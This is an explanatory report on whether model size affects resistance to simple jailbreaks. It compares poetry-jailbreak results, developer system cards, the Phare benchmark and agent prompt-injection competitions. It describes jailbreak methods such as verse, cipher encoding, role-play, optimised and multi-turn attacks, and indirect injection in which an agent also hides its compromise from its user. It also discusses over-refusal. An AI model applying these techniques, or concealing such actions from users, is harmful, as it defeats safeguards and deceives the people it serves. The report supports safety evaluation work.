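# Does Model Size Improve Safety Against Simple Jailbreaks? The Evidence That Smaller Models Sometimes Refuse More Reliably

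## Refusals, jailbreaks and model size: the terms and the question

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. A refusal is a reply that clearly declines the request. This training is imperfect, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings or contexts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

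Most developers offer their models in several sizes. The bigger ones are generally better at mathematics, coding and reading. There is a decent argument that they are also easier to trick, although it is natural to suppose the opposite. Testing either view takes some care because studies use "size", "refusal" and "success" to mean different things.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This process adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report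 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, and has not yet been trained to withhold any of it.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a typical recipe. People write examples of good replies, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People also compare replies, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

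Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. If the examples and preferences favour declining, the model learns to decline. Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they collect or build jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Since they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, they are always somewhat behind the attackers.

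Safety training also covers a much narrower range of material than pretraining. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that a model can therefore learn abilities that no safety example covers. Developers also don't have to put the same effort into safety training for every model they sell.

A commercial chatbot also contains more than one model. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with other components, and systems like it may include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of harmful requests with a procedure for scoring the replies, separates these system-level defences from the ones inside the model. When a finished product blocks a tester's prompt, the block may come from the filter, in which case it shows nothing about the effect of model size.

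### Simple jailbreaks and optimised attacks

Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak attack as one in which the attacker takes a request P that the developer trained the model to refuse and sends a modified prompt P′ instead, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. In their setting, the attacker has only the chat window and no access to the weights, the training data or the developer's standing instructions.

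A simple jailbreak is a fixed rewording of a request, sent once. The tester might put the request into verse, wrap it in a role-play, translate it into a less common language or encode it. The tester uses the same method for every model and doesn't adapt it to any model's replies. The attacks in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which restyle requests as poems and stories, are simple in this sense because each uses a single prompt, with no steering over several turns and no optimisation against feedback.

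An optimised attack adapts to its target. Some methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the input would make a compliant answer more likely, and repeat the calculation until the model complies. Other methods don't need access to the weights. NIST describes setups in which one language model writes prompts, a judge scores the target's responses, and the attacking model revises its prompts. It also describes conversations that begin with harmless messages and move towards the harmful request over many turns.

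These two types of test can rank the same models differently. An optimised attack is adapted to each model's weaknesses, while a fixed poem is not, so a model can pass the poem test because its developer trained it against poems or because it could not understand this one. Low success for a fixed rewording is therefore weak evidence about how a model would fare against someone who kept trying, but better evidence about casual misuse, where a person copies a known trick and gives up if it fails.

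The word "universal" has different meanings in this literature. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses it for a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests on one model. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* uses it for an attack that has some success on every model family tested.

### How testers compute an attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a judge labels as answered. A lower ASR is safer. Measuring it requires a set of prompts, a model, a number of tries per prompt and a judge, usually another language model that reads each reply and marks whether it is harmful compliance.

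Suppose a tester takes 400 harmful requests (HarmBench has 400 text ones), puts each into verse and sends each poem once to a model. The judge marks 50 of the replies as harmful. Then

ASR = 50 / 400 = 12.5%.

To measure the effect of the verse, the tester also has to send the same 400 requests in plain form. If the model answers 40 of those, the plain ASR is 10% and the verse has added 2.5 percentage points. If it answers none, the verse accounts for the whole 12.5%. Two models with the same ASR on the poems can therefore differ a lot in how much the verse raised it.

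The number of tries per prompt can affect the measured ASR. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran each prompt once and scored that reply. Mazeika and colleagues removed the randomness by having each model always pick its most likely next token. For tests with several tries per prompt, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an ASR averaged over all tries from one that counts a prompt as successful if any try succeeds.

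Those two versions can differ greatly. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If all 400 poems have p = 0.125, the average ASR over ten tries is around 12.5%, but the any-of-ten ASR is about 74%. If instead 50 of the poems always work and the other 350 never do, both figures are 12.5%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mixing one-try and best-of-many figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. A comparison between a small model and a large one therefore needs the same number of tries for each.

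Judges also apply different standards. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer as a success for the attacker, whatever its quality. *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete answer that addresses the malicious intent. The permitted length of a reply can also change the measured success rate, which is why Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 tokens. And judges make mistakes, possibly more often on one model's replies than on another's.

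### What "size" can mean

Strictly speaking, model size is the number of parameters. Developers count them in billions, so an "8B" model has eight billion. The largest models with downloadable weights now have about a trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release of one in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

A dense model uses essentially all its parameters on every token, so one number is enough to describe its size. Many large models now use a different design called mixture-of-experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this design replaces one block of the network with a set of smaller "expert" networks and a routing function that sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, an early model of this kind from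 the French company Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active per token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the amount of computation depends on the active count, while the model's capacity to store knowledge depends on the total.

A model's size can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, and the two can rank models differently. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presents dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters together with Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion in total and 41 billion active. Mistral AI's later Small 4 has 119 billion in total and 6 billion active, so it is more than eight times as large as the dense 14B model by total parameters but less than half as large by active ones. Jailbreak research has no settled choice between the two counts. The total may matter more for whether a model can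 read an obscure cipher, since that depends on stored knowledge, but this is a guess.

Some researchers use capability, meaning a model's score on general tests, instead of size. The UK AI Security Institute compares robustness to attack with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Capability is arguably more relevant to the arguments about jailbreaks, but it differs from size. A new small model can outscore an old large one, and a developer can raise a small model's scores by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model.

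For many commercial models, the developer doesn't publish a parameter count, so outsiders have only the product name and price to judge size by. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) treats GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, cheap tiers from OpenAI and Anthropic, as the smaller models of their families. That ordering is very likely right, but outsiders cannot tell whether the cheap model is half the size of the expensive one or a fiftieth.

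A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name. Researchers compare models within a family to try to isolate the effect of size, assuming that the models share a training method. But the models can differ in more than size. Mistral 3, for example, includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models. A small model may also have learned from a large one's outputs while the large one learned from something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build and safeguard most of their advanced models, so outsiders often can't check for such differences.

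### Two opposed expectations

Larger models might refuse more reliably because they are better at recognizing harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues describe a refusal mechanism as one in which the model identifies a request as harmful and then declines to carry it out. If refusal works that way, a model that understands text better should be harder to fool with a disguised request. It should recognize a request for a weapon inside a short story about a chemist, even if no safety example ever featured a chemist. The UK AI Security Institute mentions, as a reasonable prior expectation, that more capable systems might resist attacks better even without additional safeguards.

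The case against larger models being safer starts from the same skill, because a request in cipher can only work on a model that can read the cipher. A weaker model returns nonsense or asks what the user means, and the attack fails. Wei and colleagues call the underlying problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining gives the model an ability, but safety training doesn't cover inputs that use it, so the model answers as if the request were ordinary. On this view, each new ability gives attackers another possible way to disguise a request, and making a model larger can make it less safe unless its safety training expands too.

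Increasing model size could reduce safety over one range of sizes and improve it over another. Decoding a request and recognising it as harmful are separate steps, and size might help with each at a different rate. Suppose the smallest model in a family cannot decode a request written in cipher, the middle one decodes it but does not recognise it as harmful, and the largest decodes it and refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) would rise with size and then fall. Researchers would conclude that size hurts safety if they tested only the two smaller models, and that it helps if they tested only the two larger ones.

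### Refusing more, resisting better, doing less harm

When people call a smaller model "safer", they may mean that it refuses more often, that it is harder to jailbreak, or that it is less dangerous once jailbroken. The same model can be safer in one of these senses and less safe in another.

Take the refusal rate first, the share of requests that a model declines. It would be the mirror image of ASR if every reply were either a refusal or a harmful answer, but many replies are neither. Wei and colleagues keep a third category, "unclear", for cases where the model did not understand the prompt or wandered off the subject. An incoherent reply of this sort lowers the ASR exactly as much as a refusal does. Here are invented results for two models on the 400 poems:

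| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 150 | 340 |
| Incoherent replies | 200 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 60 |
| Refusal rate | 37.5% | 85% |
| ASR | 12.5% | 15% |

The smaller model is slightly harder to jailbreak with this attack, but it refuses less than half as often as the larger one. If a tester published only the bottom row, readers might think the smaller model was more cautious.

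A high refusal rate does not prove that a model has good judgement. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but be useless. A milder version of this fault is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program, because it resembles a harmful one. Testers have to include harmless prompts to tell caution from over-refusal.

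How dangerous a model's harmful answers are depends on what they contain. The smaller model's 50 answers might be vague or wrong, while the larger model's 60 might be accurate enough to use. A small model could even have a much higher ASR and still give a criminal less help. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice. A judge that marks only whether the model complied gives the same score to instructions that fail as to instructions that work.

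## Small and large versions of the same commercial model

The claim that smaller models refuse more reliably comes from a few paragraphs in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, which Bisconti and colleagues released in November 2025. They were mainly studying the effect of verse rather than model size. They tested 25 models from nine companies and found that the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from about 8% for plain requests to 43% for the same requests rewritten as poems. Within some companies' product lines, the cheaper models seemed to resist attacks better, which they called a "scale paradox".

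For some commercial models, the small version refuses simple jailbreaks more reliably than the large one, but this doesn't hold for about as many others in the same data. The scores OpenAI publishes for its own models are also mixed, with some favoring the smaller version and others the larger.

### How the poetry test worked

Bisconti and colleagues used two sets of poems. They wrote the first set, 20 poems in English and Italian, by hand. Eight are requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six with cyberattacks, three with manipulating people and three with getting an AI system out of human control.

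The second set is much larger. It starts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons with 1,200 harmful requests spread evenly over 12 categories, such as privacy violations, hate and violent crime. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote each request as verse in a single pass, following the same instructions each time. Bisconti and colleagues gave it five of their own poems as style examples. They discarded the rewrites that had drifted into a different category of harm, fewer than 1% of the total.

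They then sent each prompt once to each model, with no follow-up, through the developer's ordinary interface and with its default safety settings. Because they never adapted a poem to a particular model, this is a simple jailbreak. They also sent the 1,200 requests in plain form, which brought the total to roughly 60,000 replies from 25 models.

Three language models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) judged each reply as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people looked at the replies on which the models disagreed. Five annotators also gave 2,100 labels to 600 replies, about 1% of the total, and mostly agreed with the judges. A reply counted as unsafe if it contained instructions, technical details or useful advice for the harmful task, or simply went along with the request.

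Everything else counted as safe. Bisconti and colleagues write that smaller models "refuse more often", but they had no separate label for refusals, so they measured only how rarely a model gave a harmful answer. One of their sample safe replies treats the poem as a metaphor and makes a bland remark about it, without refusing.

All three judges are also among the 25 models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems as well. A majority vote limits the effect of one biased judge, but the overlap is still a reason for caution when one of these models scores well.

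### The results, family by family

On the 20 handwritten poems, ASR rose with model size in OpenAI's GPT-5 line, from 0% for GPT-5 nano, the cheapest, to 5% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for the full GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 10%, against 35% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bisconti and colleagues conclude from such results that smaller models do better "consistently" within a provider's range, citing the GPT-5, Claude and Grok families. They guess that a small model may miss the request hidden in the verse, or refuse by default when it is unsure.

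The table below gives their results for every family as ASRs in per cent. Each row lists the models from smaller to larger, as far as outsiders can tell.

| Family | Models | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 plain requests | The same 1,200 in verse | Safer in verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, full | 0, 5, 10 | 0.8, 2.2, 1.1 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 | Smallest |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10, 45, 35 | 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 | Smallest |
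| Mistral | Small 3.2, Magistral Medium, Large | 80, 95, 85 | 22.0, 22.9, 20.8 | 65.5, 77.2, 69.4 | Smallest |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75, 90, 100 | 8.7, 7.8, 10.2 | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 | No clear difference |
| Grok 4 | Fast, full | 45, 35 | 7.8, 16.0 | 35.6, 34.4 | No clear difference |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 65, 50 | 3.9, 0.8 | 23.3, 8.9 | Larger |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | 70, 70 | 11.5, 5.1 | 49.6, 43.4 | Larger |
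| Qwen3 | 32B, Max | 70, 90 | 9.7, 2.9 | 69.1, 55.4 | Larger |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.1, V3.2-Exp | 85, 95, 95 | 13.3, 8.8, 7.5 | 67.6, 76.7, 71.9 | Versions, not sizes |
| Kimi K2 | K2, K2 Thinking | 75, 75 | 6.8, 5.3 | 64.7, 39.0 | Versions, not sizes |

Of the eight families with more than one size, the smallest model does best in three, a larger one in three, and two show no clear difference. Neither smaller nor larger models consistently do better across these families.

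The GPT-5 family is the strongest evidence that smaller models sometimes refuse more reliably. Its three models rank in the same order by ASR in both sets of poems, but not for plain requests, where GPT-5 mini has the highest ASR. The verse therefore seems to cause the ranking. It raised ASR by about 5 percentage points for the full GPT-5 and by less than 1 point for nano.

The Claude results support the claim only in part. Haiku was clearly the hardest to jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* confirms that it belongs to the company's "small-model class". But Sonnet did worse than Opus on both sets, although Opus is the higher tier and should have done worst if size determined the results. Haiku also gave harmful replies to 2.3% of the plain requests but only 0.6% of the poems, so disguising the requests made it less likely to comply. Perhaps the poems made it more cautious,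 or perhaps it didn't understand them. The ASR alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The discussion is wrong about Grok, at least for poems. Grok 4 Fast did worse than Grok 4 on the handwritten poems (45% against 35%) and about the same on the larger set. The smaller model did 8 points better on plain requests, but this advantage did not extend to poems.

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are downloadable and have public parameter counts. The 20B model gave harmful answers to 23.3% of the poems, and the 120B model to 8.9%. The 120B model was also one of the three judges, so it graded its own replies. This could have biased the results in its favor, but a reply passed as safe only if a second judge agreed. The larger model also did better on the handwritten poems and on plain requests.

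Llama 4 shows the same pattern on the larger set, with a smaller gap. It is not a clean test of size, though, because Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each token and differ only in their total number of parameters. Qwen3's smaller model did better on the 20 handwritten poems, with an attack success rate of 70% against 90%, but its larger model did better on the set of 1,200, by almost 14 points. The handwritten poems alone would have made Qwen3 look like another example of the scale paradox.

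The last two rows don't compare sizes, but Kimi K2 is a useful yardstick. K2 and K2 Thinking have the same number of parameters. The second has had extra training to reason at length before it answers. Its ASR on the 1,200 poems was 39.0% against 64.7%, a gap of almost 26 points with no change in size at all. On the same poems, the widest gap between two sizes in any one family is about 14 points. (K2 Thinking was a judge too, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.)

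Differences between companies are larger still. Averaged over each company's models, the ASR on the 1,200 poems ranged from 5.2% for Anthropic to 72.0% for DeepSeek. Bisconti and colleagues write that the provider predicted vulnerability better than size or capability did. This conclusion fits their data better than the scale paradox does.

### Twenty poems against 1,200

How seriously should anyone take a ranking that rests on 20 poems? Take the two ends of the GPT-5 line. Nano gave 0 harmful replies out of 20 and the full model gave 2. Suppose that the two models were in fact equally easy to fool, so that the two harmful replies landed at random among the 40. There are 780 ways to pick two replies out of 40. In 190 of them both belong to GPT-5, and in another 190 both belong to nano. The chance of a split this lopsided is therefore

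p = (190 + 190) / 780 ≈ 0.49.

This calculation is Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. A result of 0.49 means that two identical models would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The rates of 0%, 5% and 10% differ by only one poem at each step, so their order alone is not evidence that model size affects safety.

The gap between the Claude models is larger, and the statistical evidence for it is slightly stronger. Haiku gave 2 harmful replies and Sonnet gave 9, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03. Opus gave 7, but the p-value for its difference from Haiku is about 0.13, which is too high for most researchers to accept as a finding.

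On the 1,200 poems the comparison is much sharper. With this many prompts one can use the standard error, which measures how far a gap would typically move by chance if someone drew a fresh set of prompts of the same kind. For two models with ASRs p₁ and p₂ on n prompts each, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

For GPT-5 (0.0614) and GPT-5 nano (0.0147) with n = 1,200, the standard error of the gap is 0.0078. The gap is 0.0467, or six standard errors. Chance almost never produces a gap above three standard errors, so GPT-5 nano really was harder to fool with these poems. If anything, six is an underestimate, because the formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but both models received the same poems, and some poems probably work better than others on both.

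The same calculation for gpt-oss gives a gap of nearly ten standard errors in the opposite direction, in favour of the larger model. Qwen3's gap also favours the larger model, by about seven standard errors, and Llama 4's gap is about three. Haiku beats Opus by seven standard errors and Sonnet by ten. The direction of the gap differs between model families, and collecting more poems of the same kind would not change that.

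Some other gaps do disappear. On the handwritten poems, the Gemini models were at 75%, 90% and 100%, from smallest to largest. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.047 for the difference between the smallest and the largest, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. On the 1,200 poems they are at 64.8%, 65.8% and 66.7%, a total spread of about one standard error. The earlier gap may be partly luck, since anyone who compares this many pairs will find one or two below 0.05 by chance. Mistral Small's lead over Mistral Large, at about two standard errors, is also weak evidence.

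But the two sets also differ in how the poems were written and what they cover. The handwritten poems worked much better, with an average ASR of 62% against 43%, and they concentrate on weapons, hacking and AI control, while the larger set includes defamation and bad medical advice. Sonnet 4.5's ASR was 45% on the handwritten poems and under 10% on the larger set. Gemini's tiers may well differ on skilfully written poems about weapons and hardly differ on machine-written ones about other subjects, but twenty prompts are too few to tell.

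One program wrote all 1,200 poems in one style, so even this large sample can't show how the results might change if a person or a different model had written them. The standard error accounts for chance in which requests were included, but not for that possible change.

### What developers report about their own tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with major releases, which describe the model's abilities and safety tests. Some cards include scores for several model tiers. These scores have an advantage over outside tests for comparing sizes, because the developer can run every tier on the same prompts with its product filters switched off.

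The clearest example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which covers the flagship Astra, the cheaper Sol and the still cheaper Luna. OpenAI collected a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking and tested all three models on it. The figures below are the percentage of attacks each model resisted, so higher is safer.

| Category | Astra | Sol | Luna |
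|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

These results are nearly the reverse of the scale paradox. Astra does best in every row, and Luna does worst in four of the five. Averaged over the rows, the attacks succeeded about 4% of the time against Astra, 15% against Sol and 20% against Luna. OpenAI's error ranges imply around 400 prompts per category, so most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

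The exception is cyber, the one row where Luna, the cheapest model, beat a more expensive one. It scored almost 8 points higher than Sol, and that gap is probably not chance either. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones, so its lead in cyber may partly reflect over-refusal.

Unlike the poems, these prompts were originally written by attacker models to beat earlier GPT models. Nobody adapted them to the GPT-6 models, so they count as simple jailbreaks here. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, but the GPT-6 models may have trained on prompts similar to the other half. The table therefore partly reflects how well each tier learned from OpenAI's training against jailbreaks. Larger models may learn more from such training, or OpenAI may have given them more of it. The card says only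 that Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra.

The jailbreaks also produced a much larger gap between the models than an ordinary refusal test did. On OpenAI's standard test of severe biology requests, Astra and Sol both gave safe replies 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%, a gap of 1.3 points between the top and bottom tiers. On the severe biology jailbreaks, the gap between the same two models was 25 points.

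In the previous generation, GPT-5.6, the tiers were much closer together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares the flagship Sol with Terra and Luna, which it describes as smaller. The prompts are difficult conversations based on real user traffic, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Most are presumably not deliberate jailbreaks. Terra gave safe replies more often than Sol in seven of eight categories, and Luna did so in six.

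That is weak support for smaller models, because most of the differences are under 2 percentage points. On extremism, Terra and Luna scored 98.1% and Sol 96.2%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, in which case the difference is one conversation. The main exception was gore, where the larger model did better. Sol scored 70.8%, Terra 60.0% and Luna 58.5%. These figures are consistent with a set of 65 conversations, and with so few, even a 12-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

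A separate test in the same card used simulated users who kept up long conversations about self-harm. Terra's replies complied with policy 94.7% of the time, Luna's 90.5% and Sol's 85.6%. This is the card's best result for the smaller models, but the test measures behaviour over many turns and has little to do with fixed rewordings.

A month later OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), subtitled *August Updates*, reports results for the same eight categories, this time with the models at their lowest reasoning settings. Luna was now ahead of Sol on gore, 86.5% to 76.5%, reversing the July result. It was also ahead on both categories of sexual content and, apparently by one conversation again, on extremism. Sol led in the other four.

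In at least one case in Anthropic's figures, the more capable model did slightly worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 calls Claude Mythos Preview the company's most capable model. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, that model gave harmless replies to 97.84% of single requests that broke the rules, compared with about 99.2% for the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed more than twice as often, although both failed rarely. Judging from the summary, the requests were mostly direct, so the result is evidence about refusal in general more than about jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model.

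### Why a product line is a poor test of size

If Haiku 4.5 resists jailbreaks written as poems better than Sonnet 4.5 does, the reason hardly matters to someone choosing between the two. But the result alone doesn't show that model size caused the difference.

OpenAI calls Terra and Luna smaller than Sol but gives no parameter counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 ranks the company's Sonnet models below its Opus and Mythos models by capability rather than size. Without parameter counts, outsiders can't plot ASR against size. Among the families in the poetry data that offer a choice of sizes, only gpt-oss and Llama 4 have public parameter counts for every model, and in both the larger model did better on the 1,200 poems. Two families are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the best examples of the scale paradox come from models whose sizes are unpublished, which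 slightly weakens the case for it.

Release dates are another problem. The Claude comparison mixes Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Mistral Large dates from November 2024, months before the Mistral models beside it. Developers keep learning new ways to train against jailbreaks, so a newer small model may do better because it is newer. The GPT-6 results show how large the effect can be. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 tier, resisted 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, whereas the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 5.8%. Comparing the two by size alone would wrongly credit this twelvefold difference to Luna's smaller size. The comparison is also unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's attackers built those prompts to beat earlier models.

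Tiers released on the same date can also differ in training, through distillation or unequal effort on safety. A developer might also make the cheap model quicker to refuse, since customers who use it for simple tasks will seldom notice. Any of these would produce a gap between tiers that has nothing to do with the number of parameters. Even a shared training recipe would not prove that size caused the gap, because a developer can give the tiers the same types of data in different amounts.

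Filters can also affect the results of outside tests. In the July card, OpenAI says it serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway. It doesn't list Luna among the models that have them. OpenAI's own scores exclude the effect of such filters. Bisconti and colleagues tested earlier models through the ordinary interfaces with default settings, so their results include the effect of any filter that a developer ran by default. If a filter covered only some tiers, part of the gap between those tiers and the others is due to the filter.

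## Benchmarks and competitions across many deployed models

Comparing models within one product line is a poor test of the effect of size because the models can also differ in age, training and filters. Those differences might partly average out across dozens of models from many developers. Several groups have made this broader comparison, and most found that a model's size or capability poorly predicts how well it resists attack. Any trend usually favours the more capable models, with encoded requests as the main exception. One study found a strong relationship, also in favour of capable models, but it used attacks that adapted to their targets.

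### Phare: known jailbreaks in three languages

Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, runs a safety benchmark called Phare. Its second version, presented in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), added a jailbreak module with three kinds of attack. Encoding attacks write the request in another form, such as a cipher. Framing attacks put it in a context that seems legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Injection attacks add text disguised as a new instruction that overrides the old ones. Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* page lists about 3,600 private prompts and 1,000 public ones for the module. The benchmark is in English, French and Spanish. The attacks are well-documented ones from published research and known exploits, so the module mostly tests simple jailbreaks.

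Berenstein reports "no meaningful correlation" between model size and resistance to these jailbreaks, but he gives no coefficient and doesn't explain how Giskard ranked by size the many commercial models whose parameter counts are secret. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), the benchmark's research paper, doesn't provide these details because it covers an earlier version with 17 models and no jailbreak module.

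The announcement contradicts itself on encoding attacks. Berenstein first writes that less capable models resist them better, probably because they struggle to decode the request, but a few paragraphs later he lists encoding among the areas where more capable models are safer. The second statement is probably a slip, because Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, the benchmark's own page of trends, lists encoding as an exception both to the rule that larger models are safer and to the rule that more capable models are safer.

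Giskard also writes on the trends page that larger models are "generally safer", which seems to conflict with the announcement's statement that there is "no meaningful correlation" between size and jailbreak resistance. Both claims can be true, because the trends page covers all of Phare, including a module on harmful advice in which larger models did significantly better, whereas the announcement's claim covers only jailbreaks. Within the jailbreak module, larger models might also do worse on encoding but better on the other attacks, so that the two effects cancel out. Giskard would have to publish the trend for each kind of attack to settle this. For now, Phare's results support a small-model advantage on encoding and give no good reason to expect one on framing or injection.

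The differences between developers are much clearer. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted less than 50%, and the lowest score was 27%. The poetry study found a similarly wide spread between companies. In *Choosing safer LLMs*, a July 2026 event notice, Giskard described the gap between providers as widening across the 71 models it had tested by then.

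Giskard has a commercial interest in some of these findings, because buyers have more reason to pay for testing if they can't judge a model's safety by its size or general ability. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance also fund Phare. Google's funding is less of a concern because its models scored so badly.

### A public competition to attack AI agents

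The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion with a very different test. In December 2025 it compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, with how often a set of attacks worked on them, and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.097).

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the data accounts for. If it were 1, every model would sit exactly on the line, and its GPQA score would be enough to work out its ASR. If it were 0, the line would do no better than guessing the average ASR for every model. At 0.097, capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and something else accounts for the rest. (The trend line on Giskard's page, which compares capability with safety across all of Phare's modules, has an R² of 0.30.)

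The attacks came from a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the 2025 paper on the competition, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts over a month to get 22 models to break their rules. Around 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The models were working as agents, able to use tools and take actions, in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the model was a medical clerk and the attacker tried to obtain another patient's records.

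Attackers could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, such as a web page. The second method, indirect prompt injection, had an ASR of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Gray Swan and the institute then selected 4,700 of the competition's attacks and ran them against 19 models.

These results are limited evidence about simple jailbreaks. Competitors saw each reply and could refine their attacks, so the prompts were originally optimised, although the later runs used them as fixed text. Many of the scenarios also test whether an agent obeys its employer's rules, which is different from refusing to help with a crime. For example, the clerk would be right to read out those records to the patient they belong to.

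The correlation is also stronger than an R² of 0.097 may suggest. That R² corresponds to a correlation coefficient (r) of about −0.31, so a model one standard deviation above average on GPQA would have an expected ASR about 0.31 standard deviations below average. If the plot includes all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from roughly −0.67 to +0.17. Nineteen models are therefore too few to distinguish no relationship from a fairly strong one in which more capable models are much safer.

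*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* acknowledges a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success rate (ASR), but downplays it by citing particular pairs of models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different ASRs. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as at least ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to attack. These pairs show that capability and size don't determine ASR on their own, but not that their average effect is zero.

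Gray Swan ran a second competition with new models, and the result was almost the same. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. This time all the attacks were indirect, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid from its user that anything had gone wrong. ASRs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA score and ASR was again −0.31 (p = 0.3).

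Neither result is significant alone. Combining them gives a p-value of about 0.10, but this assumes that all the models are independent, and models from the same developer are not. A small advantage for capable models therefore seems more likely than not, but the evidence is weak. Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so more data may follow.

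Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 successful attacks and sent them to every model as fixed text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the easiest model to attack in the live competition, had an ASR of 45% here, slightly lower than Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, at 2.5%. So switching from adaptive to fixed attacks changed some of the ranking, even with the same scenarios and the same pool of attackers.

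### Defensive effort

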